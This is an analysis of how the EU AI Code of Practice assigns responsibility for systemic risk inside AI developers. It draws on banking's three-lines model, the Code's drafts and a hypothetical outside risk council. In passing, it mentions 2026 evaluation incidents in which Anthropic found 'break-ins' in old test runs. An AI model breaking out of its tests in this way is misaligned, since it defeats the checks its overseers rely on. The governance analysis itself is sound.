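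Arndorfer and Minto argue for adding external auditors and supervisors as a fourth line but don't test the idea. They also warn that it could backfire, because people who know outsiders will read a document may behave differently. An AI company's auditor might well write a softer report if it went straight to the AI Office.

Cases like these include only banks where something went wrong, because nobody writes a report when a risk department stops a trader early. They show how the lines can fail but not how often they do.

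It is also unclear how many of the failed banks had three lines in practice. According to the Financial Stability Board, risk departments before the crisis lacked the authority, stature and independence to restrain the rest of the bank. Many boards had no risk committee, and the committees that existed often lacked experience and independence from management. The crisis is therefore poor evidence against a three-line structure that works as intended.

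But banks didn't find that structure easy to build afterwards either. The Financial Stability Board asked supervisors to rate surveyed firms in seven areas. Nearly half didn't meet all the criteria for the risk management function, and nearly half fell short on defining the risk committee's responsibilities. In emerging and developing economies, nearly 65 per cent missed some of the criteria for the risk function. These were large, closely supervised institutions, more than four years after the crisis. The firms had made the most progress in defining the board's responsibilities, which is perhaps the easiest part to do on paper.

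The review didn't examine whether the better-rated firms lost less money, so it doesn't show whether the structure reduces risk. But it suggests that companies signing the Code will find it easier to allocate the four responsibilities than to give the people who hold them real authority.

Researchers also have no single three-lines model to test. Mabwe, Ring and Webb (2017), in *Operational risk and the three lines of defence in UK financial institutions*, found no common understanding of the model among the institutions they studied. Several had split the first line in two, usually labelled 1a and 1b. A study that grouped all of these together would average over quite different arrangements. Researchers studying the Code would have the same difficulty, because two companies can meet the general duty in Measure 8.1 with very different people in charge.

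### What carries over to AI developers

The bank studies measure risk to the bank itself, while the Code addresses harm to people outside the company. Even a perfect study of banks would therefore show only that a strong risk officer helps a company control the risks it cares about.

Schuett doubts that findings from other industries transfer well to AI companies, because these companies concentrate on research and their technology has much broader uses. He suggests that they ask how to implement the three lines model effectively instead of whether it is effective. That is sensible advice for a company that has already decided to use the model, but a regulator still needs to know whether it is effective, which is harder to find out for AI companies.

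Few companies are likely to come under the systemic risk duties, so even a large benefit from separation might not show up in incident counts after a decade. Suppose there are 16 such companies, slightly more than the Code's Chairs expected, and half of them separate their risk executive properly. Suppose also that a company without this separation has a 5 per cent chance of a serious incident each year, and that separation halves that chance. Over ten years, the expected number of incidents would be two among the eight separated companies and four among the other eight. With numbers this small, there is about a one in four chance that the separated companies would have at least as many incidents as the others.

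**There are few recorded losses.** Because few banks fail, researchers studying banks used daily share prices, which give about 250 observations a year even for a bank that never fails. Nothing similar exists for systemic risk. Many AI developers aren't listed, and a share price would hardly reflect a small chance of harm to strangers.

Near misses are the best substitute, but they are hard to compare across companies. When Anthropic searched its old test runs in 2026, it found the break-ins, which a less careful company would have missed. In a count of incidents across companies, that search would have made Anthropic look worse. A company with a strong risk executive will probably report more near misses, at least at first.

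**The risks change quickly.** A bank's risk department in 2006 dealt with types of loans that had existed for centuries, though the derivatives built on them were newer. People who test AI models have to look for abilities that the last model lacked. A team that tested one generation of models well may look in the wrong place in the next, so a good record is weaker evidence that the team will do well again. This is also a reason to prefer a risk executive who can change the tests over one who can only check that the company ran them.

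The trade magazine Enterprise Risk (2020) reports from interviews that a gap in knowledge between the first and second lines made independence hard to maintain. The gap is probably wider at an AI developer. A bank's risk officer can usually hire someone who understands loans, but the people who best understand an AI model are the ones who trained it. Kerviel's colleagues accepted bad explanations of odd trades, and testers could just as easily accept a researcher's explanation of an odd test result, especially if the researcher believes it.

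The reasons why risk departments fail at banks should apply to AI companies better than the measured effects do. In both industries, a risk executive is useless if nobody listens to them, and risk control suffers when pay rewards only growth or warnings lose their force as they move up the company. At UBS, managers watered down information about the mortgage positions in general reports before it reached the top, and early warnings at OpenAI in 2026 also stalled before reaching the top.

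Evidence from AI companies would be better, but what they have published so far is hard to use here. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored published policies but did not compare the scores with what later went wrong, and a policy can describe a risk officer who has no influence. The 2026 evaluation incidents don't help either, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said which team ran its tests.

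The AI Office is better placed to find out, because it receives both the Frameworks and the serious incident reports. For the reasons above, it would take years to learn much from counting incidents. It could learn sooner by asking the same few questions after each one: who noticed the first warning, whom that person reported to, how many days passed before the overseers heard, and whether the person who wanted to stop the activity could do so.

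## How much freedom providers keep

The Code lets companies divide responsibility for systemic risk in quite different ways, so the AI Office needs to know how each one does it to compare their answers after an incident. The table ranks the sources of this freedom from narrowest to widest.

| Source of freedom | Who can use it | What it allows | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifiers such as "as suitable" and "if available" | Every signatory | Adjusting the form of a role | That the form fits its structure and risks |
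| Lighter conditions | SMEs and SMCs | One director in place of a committee, and no separate risk executive or internal audit | That it is small enough |
| The general duty alone | Every signatory | A different division of the four responsibilities | That the division works, without the presumption's help |
| Compliance outside the Code | Providers that haven't signed the safety chapter | Doing without the four responsibilities | That its own measures satisfy the AI Act |

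### Qualifiers in the text

Signatories allocate the four responsibilities across the levels of their organisation "as suitable for the Signatories' governance structure and organisational complexity". For example, a German company can give oversight to its supervisory board, an American one can give it to a committee of outside directors, and a lab with one research team can skip the layers of managers that a company with twenty teams needs. Executives can't rely on this phrase just because they don't want to be monitored, since that preference isn't part of the company's governance structure.

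"If available" applies only to the internal and external assurance providers. It is less clear whether a company can choose not to have any. A company with 3,000 staff and billions in revenue may have no internal auditors only because it never hired any, and on a literal reading it would be excused. But Measure 8.2 requires appropriate resources for everyone who holds one of the responsibilities, so a company that can easily afford auditors shouldn't be able to excuse itself by not hiring them.

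"As appropriate" also qualifies the four conditions for the presumption, which signatories have to meet "as appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". The risk probably determines how fully a company has to meet each condition. The words "all of the following" suggest that even a company with modest risks can't drop one altogether. A risk executive with two staff could be enough if the company's model only just counts as a systemic-risk model, but two staff would be far too few if the model can break into corporate networks, so the qualifier can raise the standard as well as lower it.

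### Options for small companies

In an SME or SMC, one director can be responsible for oversight, one executive can handle support and monitoring, and the directors' periodic assessment can serve as assurance. The Code assigns oversight "primarily" to that director, which implies that the other directors keep some of it. The Code does not relax the requirements for ownership or Measures 8.2 and 8.3 for smaller companies, so a startup with only one person working on risk must still give that person time, information and computing power.

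Only the option on oversight uses the word "may". The text on assurance states that the directors of a small company periodically assess its risk processes. This is an alternative to having a head of audit with an audit function, although the literal wording could also mean an extra duty. An extra duty would leave small companies with more to do than large ones, which Recital 8 rules out by calling for "simplified ways of compliance" for SMEs and SMCs.

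The size limits are more generous to AI companies than they look. Under the EU's standard definition, an SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet total of at most €43 million. A 2025 Commission recommendation sets the corresponding limits for SMCs at 750 staff, €150 million and €129 million. Because a company has to stay under only one of the two financial limits, a lab with 200 staff, almost no revenue and €2 billion worth of chips could count as an SME. Companies normally keep the status until they have exceeded the limits for two years in a row, which is a long time in this industry. If another company owns a quarter or more of the lab, that company's figures may be added to the lab's, which could put the lab over the limits.

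A lab like this could build one of the most capable models in the world. The AI Office could then argue that the lab's simplified arrangements aren't "appropriate for the systemic risks", and that recital 8 allows simplification only "as proportionate". This argument might not succeed, because the simplified options depend only on a company's size. A careful lab would appoint a separate risk executive when it starts to train a frontier model, however few people it employs.

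### Meeting the Measure without the four conditions

A signatory of any size can comply by fulfilling the general duty without meeting the conditions. The Measure "is presumed to be fulfilled, if" a company meets them, so they are sufficient but not necessary. If they were compulsory, the earlier instruction to allocate responsibilities "as suitable" would have almost no purpose.

A company that fails one condition loses the presumption for the whole Measure, just like a company that meets none. For example, a company might have a good risk committee, clear owners and an internal audit department, but a risk executive who also runs product development. In practice, the AI Office would be unlikely to treat this company like one that meets none of the conditions. The company could show that the Code recommends three of its four arrangements, and concentrate on defending the fourth.

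The general duty is looser, but it still requires the company to define all four responsibilities clearly and allocate them across several levels. The company couldn't, for example, give all four to the Head of Research, even if it defined them clearly, because the Head of Research can't act as the supervisory side of the board and also give it assurance.

The Measure gives little guidance on how well a company must divide responsibilities. A company could spread them over three levels and still give the monitoring to someone too junior to object. Whether this meets the duty depends more on the Code's recitals and glossary than on the Measure.

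### Complying outside the Code

Providers that don't sign the safety chapter have the most freedom on paper. Article 55 of the AI Act requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't mention risk executives, committees or auditors, so in theory they could comply with a quite different organisation from the one the Code describes.

Providers that don't sign the Code still have to justify their measures to the AI Office. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*, a law firm's analysis of the final Code, suggests that the AI Office may, for practical reasons, want standards comparable to the Code's. It adds that holding non-signatories to the Code itself would undermine its voluntary nature. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, similarly describes the Code as informing the Commission's assessment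 of non-signatories' approaches.

A non-signatory should therefore expect the AI Office to ask who checks its research department's work. Having no one do this wouldn't automatically breach Article 55, but the company would have to explain how it would notice that its researchers had misjudged a dangerous model. That is hard to do without describing something close to monitoring.

The maximum fine is the same for every provider, at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Latham & Watkins, following the Code doesn't rule out a fine, but the AI Office will take it into account when it sets the amount. So a company that stays outside the Code has more freedom in how it organises itself but less protection if something goes wrong.

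### What limits the leeway

The glossary that the Future of Life Institute reproduces defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" and refers to "best practices, the state of the art, or other more innovative" methods. Best practice here means what providers of systemic-risk models accept as best.

A company's freedom depends partly on what its competitors do. If fifteen of sixteen providers had a separate risk executive, the sixteenth would struggle to show that its own arrangement was appropriate. Practice isn't that uniform yet. In the 2025 study of twelve providers' frameworks, only three had oversight by a board-level risk committee. But a company can't rely entirely on its competitors' weak arrangements, because under recital 1 appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice.

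The word "necessary" also protects companies. Two rival evaluation departments that check each other might well catch more mistakes than one, but if one good department and an outside reviewer would be enough, the AI Office couldn't require two departments as "appropriate".

The general duty in Measure 8.1 calls for a "suitable" allocation of responsibilities, and recital 9 requires companies to read every Measure in light of the Code's objective. An arrangement that suits a company's structure but leaves its risks unmonitored doesn't serve that objective. A company's lawyer could argue, with some basis in the wording, that the drafters would have written "appropriate" if they had meant the stricter term, but recital 9 largely answers that objection.

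Recital 3 requires risk assessment and mitigation to be proportionate to the risks and doesn't mention cost. Recital 8 takes company size into account, but only for SMEs and SMCs. Within the Code, a large provider can therefore argue that its risks are low, but it has a much weaker case that a risk executive is too expensive. The general principle of proportionality in EU law does weigh burdens, but one executive's salary is tiny next to the cost of training a frontier model. It would also help a large provider little to argue that nobody has proved a separate executive reduces risk. Recital 7 applies the precautionary principle, under which missing evidence isn't a reason to wait, and does so particularly for risks that the available data can't fully assess.

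Measure 10.1 also requires signatories to record their key decisions. If they rely on a certain best practice, or on a more advanced or innovative method, to adhere to the Code, they have to record why they chose it. Deciding to do without a risk executive is surely a key decision. A company that uses its own solution instead has to justify that choice.

A company that has left the job undone isn't relying on anything, so on a literal reading it has to record the decision but not justify it. This is odd, because the more careful company has more to write down. The literal reading probably won't help the careless company much, since it would have nothing to show when the AI Office asked how it meets Measure 8.1.

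The company may compile these records when the AI Office asks for them. It would still be wise to write the justification when it makes the decision, because reasons that first appear after a request look invented. A page or two is enough to explain which condition the company doesn't meet, who does the work instead, and what would change its mind. For example, it could commit to appointing a risk executive if the people doing the work hear about a serious test result more than two days late.

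### What changed between the drafts

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, December 2024) covered responsibility in Commitment 14. It described the division of roles in general terms, then listed "potential Key Performance Indicators", which were more concrete signs that a company was complying.

The second draft's indicators called for larger companies to appoint a Chief Risk Officer "in line with the Three Lines model". They cited the Institute of Internal Auditors for this and for a board committee supported by internal audit. The final Code doesn't name the model, but the second draft confirms that its drafters had it in mind.

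The Chairs dropped all the indicators from the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. The details therefore had to move into the Measures or be cut, and several reappear in the final Code as conditions for the presumption. The table compares the second draft with the final text.

| Subject | Second draft | Final Code | Change |
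|---|---|---|---|
| Risk executive | An indicator for larger companies, with a well-staffed risk function | A condition of the presumption; the executive also conducts risk assessments and can't run research or product | Stricter content, but optional |
| Ownership | No indicator | A responsibility of its own, with a condition covering executives and operational managers | Stricter |
| Overseers | Members of the management body in its supervisory function | The same, or another suitable independent body | Looser |
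| Overseers' information | At least everything the company documents for the authorities | "Access to information and knowledge" | Looser |
| Internal audit | For larger companies, a function that reports directly to the overseers | In the presumption, a function "or equivalent"; in the general duty, only "if available" | Looser |
| Risk culture | Signatories "are encouraged to promote" it | Signatories "will promote" it | Stricter |
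| Lighter rules | SMEs | SMEs and SMCs | Looser |

The comparison needs some caution because the Chairs described the indicators as preliminary and nobody ever had to comply with them. A company that did not meet an indicator might have had other ways to meet Commitment 14.

The loss of the minimum list of information matters most in practice. Under that indicator, overseers would have received every document that the company prepares for the AI Office or national authorities. This would have greatly helped an outside council that depends on the Head of Research for its information. A company can still copy the old indicator into its Framework, which would take little extra work because it prepares the documents anyway.

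The Chairs explained that some of the looser wording came from feedback on the first draft, in which stakeholders asked for language that fitted different organisations, including companies without distinct board and executive functions. The Chairs responded by merging the measures into a single commitment and adopting the term "management body" from EU law. The final Code continues that approach with the phrase "as suitable for the Signatories' governance structure".

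The final Code also requires less frequent checks of whether the Framework itself is adequate. The second draft required an assessment at least every six months, but the final Code requires one at least every twelve, unless something happens that calls for an earlier one. This affects small companies in particular, since their directors can provide assurance by approving that assessment. If nothing triggers an earlier assessment, the directors of a startup might look at its risk processes once a year.

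The presumption looks like a compromise between stakeholders who wanted firm requirements and those who wanted flexibility. Companies that want certainty can follow a detailed description of an acceptable structure, and others can keep an unusual one if they can justify it. The drafters dropped some of what they had proposed in December 2024, especially on audit, but the structure that earns the presumption is in some respects more demanding than the one they started with.

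### A large company that relies on an outside council

A company of 2,000 people has no separate risk executive. Its Head of Research runs the team that tests models for dangerous capabilities. The company pays seven outside experts to sit on a council that is responsible for overseeing, supporting and monitoring its risk processes. The council meets once a month, can ask for any document, and has two part-time advisers. Internal auditors report to it.

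The company clearly loses the presumption, so it has to argue that it meets the general duty. Its case isn't bad:

- The general duty doesn't require an executive to do the monitoring. An independent body is on the list of levels, and the Code doesn't match particular responsibilities to particular levels.
- The only express bar on combining monitoring with research or product development is in the conditions, which are optional.
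- Council members don't depend on the chief executive for their careers, whereas a risk executive usually does. The evidence from banks suggests that appointing a risk officer without real power achieves little.
- Under recital 6, companies that can show "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by more efficient means deserve recognition for it.

The AI Office could start with that last point, because a company has to "demonstrate" its outcomes, and serious incidents are so rare that even a company with a bad arrangement can go years without one. The drafts had a similar principle on "AI governance and risk management", but the final recital refers to innovation in "AI Safety and Security". The change may mean that the drafters no longer had company structures in mind. This is weak evidence, because the glossary still counts governance among the ways of mitigating risk.

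A better objection to a monthly council is that monitoring is daily work. If a test goes wrong on the second day of the month, it might be four weeks before anyone outside the research department looks at it. The council couldn't follow anything like OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts.

The council would also oversee its own monitoring. If it missed a problem in March, it would have to decide in April whether its monitoring had been good enough. The internal auditors could point this out, but they would have to report it to the council.

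The council can learn most of what it wants to know only from the testers, who work for the Head of Research. It has the right to ask for any document, but it has to know which ones to ask for. The general duty doesn't specify who must conduct the tests, so this arrangement isn't a breach in itself. But if the AI Office reads the duty in light of its purpose, it will ask how the council would have found out about a result that the Head of Research preferred to interpret favourably.

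As described, the arrangement probably fails. The company has assigned monitoring to people who can't do it, so it hasn't really allocated the responsibility. It matters more that nobody outside research looks at the tests between meetings than that nobody has an executive title.

The result would change if the council had ten full-time staff who received the test data directly, could order new tests, and could contact the chief executive at any hour, and if a board committee took over oversight. The company should then meet the general duty, and the monitors might be more independent than an ordinary risk department. But the council would in effect be an external risk department, and appointing one executive would be cheaper and would also earn the presumption.

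### The Commission's report on Commitment 8

A company considering an arrangement like this can look for guidance in the European Commission's report of 28 October 2026. The Commission's catalogue lists no individual authors, only DG CNECT, the technology department that includes the AI Office.

The report's stated research question is how companies should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should prioritise when implementing the Code. It sets priorities for each of the three Measures, and its checklist covers only Measure 8.1. The Commission presents the priorities and the checklist as practical recommendations.

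Nothing in the Commission's official summary makes the report binding on companies or on the AI Office. The report could still carry legal weight if it counted as AI Office guidance, because signatories accept in recital 9 that they must read the chapter in line with "any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". They would then have to read Measure 8.1 in line with the report.

The report doesn't seem to be guidance, although the AI Office's place inside DG CNECT supports treating it that way. It answers a research question, makes recommendations, and concerns the Code rather than the Act. When the Commission wants to commit itself to a reading of a law, it usually adopts formal guidelines, and even those don't bind the courts.

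The report will probably matter anyway, because a recommendation can narrow the leeway in the Code without changing its text. If a company followed the checklist and the AI Office later objected, the company could fairly ask why the department had recommended something that the Office rejects. A company that departed from the checklist would find its choice harder to defend, even though it had broken no rule.

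The report's three steps (wording, context and purpose) can also be used to interpret the phrase "as suitable", and each leaves companies a different amount of freedom. The ordinary meaning of the phrase gives them a lot. The surrounding text gives them a little less, because the Code has separate, lighter options for small companies, and a large company can't use "as suitable" to claim them. The purpose of the rule lets companies choose who does a job, but still requires that someone does it.

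In 2025, the law firm Latham & Watkins warned that the Code's guidelines for compliance and audit structures "may conflict with existing processes and responsibility concepts". It also noted that the Code leaves several questions open, which gives providers some leeway.

The firm's warning about conflict is correct for the conditions. A company whose safety testers have always worked inside the research department has to move them, or at least put them under another executive, if it wants the presumption. That can be a serious drawback, because testers learn a lot from sitting next to the people who train the models. The warning applies much less to the general duty, under which the company can keep its structure and defend it. The firm gives no example of a structure that couldn't meet that duty.

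A regulator that answers open questions usually reduces companies' leeway. The Commission's checklist should help companies that didn't know what the Measure required, but it may be less welcome to a company with an unusual structure, which could previously point to the vagueness of the text.

### What companies publish and what the AI Office has clarified

Outsiders can check little of this, because companies publish only a summary of their Frameworks and choose how much to say about responsibility. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI explained how its safety practices fit the Code just before the Commission's enforcement powers began. An outsider can match OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to oversight and its Safety Advisory Group to support and monitoring, but can't tell from this which executive, if any, holds the second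 responsibility. Outsiders can learn even less about who monitors Anthropic's research teams from the company's best-known governance feature, its trust's power to elect directors.

The most favourable evidence is *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a University of Oxford study that compared companies' public documents with the Code's third draft. It found relevant quotes from at least five companies for most of the safety measures. The study was explicitly not a judgement on legal compliance. A matching quote shows that a company has described a practice, which is some evidence that the Code's requirements aren't outlandish. It doesn't show that the company follows the practice or that the person in charge has any authority.

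GovAI concluded that there is limited visibility into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to emerging findings about biological risks before and after release. A company can name an owner and a risk executive in its Framework without explaining how a worrying result gets from one to the other.

Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies' safety choices visible without requiring them to choose in a particular way. The idea would suit Measure 8.1. Each signatory could state who holds each of the four responsibilities, whether it relies on the presumption, and any condition it doesn't meet. The statement would fit on a page and contain almost nothing a competitor could use. The AI Office already has the unredacted Framework, which should ease any worry a company might have that admitting a departure would attract the Office's attention.

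The AI Office has so far given its most detailed clarifications on other subjects. Latham & Watkins reported that in the Code's first year, the Office assumed that signatories who hadn't yet implemented everything were acting in good faith. This gave a company that was still looking for a risk executive some time, until enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

The AI Office also meets signatories in a taskforce. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the July 2026 meeting covered marginal-risk clauses, monitoring after release, and what companies must tell copyright holders about their web crawlers. It argues that such meetings show, long before the first fines, which interpretation will prevail. If so, signatories still have little guidance on Measure 8.1 beyond the text and the October report, unless a later meeting covers it.

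The AI Office can demand documents without waiting for a meeting. It could ask a signatory for its record of the decision on who holds each responsibility, its justification for any departure from the conditions, and the minutes of its overseers' last three meetings. A company that has kept its records could answer in a few days. The documents would still not show whether researchers act on the risk executive's warnings. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier labs. Officials working there could see whether researchers act on the warnings.
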